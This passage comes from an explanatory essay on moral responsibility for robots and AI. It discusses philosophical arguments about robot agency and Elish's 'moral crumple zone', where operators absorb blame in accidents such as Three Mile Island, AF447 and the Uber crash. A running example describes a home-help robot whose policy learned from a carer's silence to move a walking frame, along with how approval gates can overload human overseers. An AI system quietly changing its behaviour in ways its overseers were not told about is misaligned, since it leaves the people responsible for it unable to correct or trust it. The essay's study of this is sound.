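The argument depends on goals that the robot cannot change, so a robot that could replace its own measure of success would come closer to being an exception. But it would have to judge the new measure by some further standard, and if its makers had written that standard, the same objection would apply to it. Koch found no uncontroversial example of such a system, so for now it is hypothetical.

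People face a similar regress, since nobody chooses the first values by which she judges all the others. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of influence matters, and that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to growing up. But they also accept Mele's view that the source of a compelled attitude need not be an agent. If so, it is hard to see why drives that evolution gave people, such as the fear of pain, do not count as compelled. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that if responsibility required being the ultimate source of one's decisions, many people would fail too. They consider a modest degree of flexibility sufficient, and think that some artificial systems have it. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument gives a good reason to look to the makers of today's robots when assigning blame, but it does not show that no robot could ever be responsible.

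For Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller, the real obstacle is that responsible agents must recognise their actions as their own. They imagine Marta, who takes a test that changes the colour of her nose if she has COVID-19. In bad light she misses the change and sets out for the cinema. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going out with COVID-19. If she does not realise that the neighbour means her, she knows that Marta is going out with COVID-19 but is not responsible, because she lacks the thought "*I* am going out with COVID-19".

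A robot can easily record that unit 4471 is moving a walking frame, but having "unit 4471" as a name or tag for itself would not give it the first-person thought "I am moving a walking frame." It is not settled what would. Some philosophers explain first-person thoughts through conscious experience. Sebastián has instead connected them with the way living things maintain themselves, and he and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine could not maintain itself in that way.

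People will get angry with robots. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* defends an "objective attitude" towards AI systems, which means treating them as things to manage and repair rather than as wrongdoers to resent. Restoring an earlier version of the home-help robot is therefore a repair, and the family would be mistaken to see it as punishment.

According to an article on AIhub, engineers use "autonomous" for a machine that works without continuous human control, while philosophers in Kant's tradition use it for a rational being that gives itself moral laws. If a company explains an accident by its robot's "autonomous nature", it can draw attention away from the people who decided how to train the robot, what it was permitted to do and where to use it.

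### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes human operators who absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the reputation of a technical system over which they had little control. The metaphor reverses the role of a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline.

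After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the crew had failed to recover from a stall. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. The manufacturer knew about the icing problem and was replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on this aircraft. Elish points out that the rules for certifying autopilots make it likely that the pilots will be blamed. An autopilot that hands over control in the specified way is considered to have worked correctly, so any failure after that is attributed to the pilot.

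The operator does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could learn of the overdoses only from patients who felt pain, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The nearest person is at greater risk of being blamed when a crash makes headlines the same day.

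Within days of the Uber crash in Arizona, the local police chief said that the company would probably not be at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been looking at her phone and was partly to blame, but she was the only person convicted over a failure with several causes.

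In the walking-frame case, the carer is the person most likely to be blamed for a failure she had little control over. The motors, sensors and safety monitor all worked, and the tidying policy did what it had learned to do, so the maker can say the robot had no faults. The event log for that night reads "Interventions: none by a person", which someone could use as evidence that she was neglectful. They could use the earlier logs the same way, unless those recorded each time she brought the frame back. The change log is her best defence because it shows that the robot had learned from her silence, and nobody had told her it would do that.

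Better oversight could make her position worse. Suppose the maker adds the approval gate, and it sends her fifty photographs a week. If she approves the walking frame by mistake while cooking, the maker has a timestamped record of her consent. It would be unfair to put most of the blame on her, because the maker designed a task that hardly anyone could do well. If she received two photographs a week, knew what her answers would change, and had the authority to pause the robot's learning, it would be fair to blame her for carelessly approving the frame.
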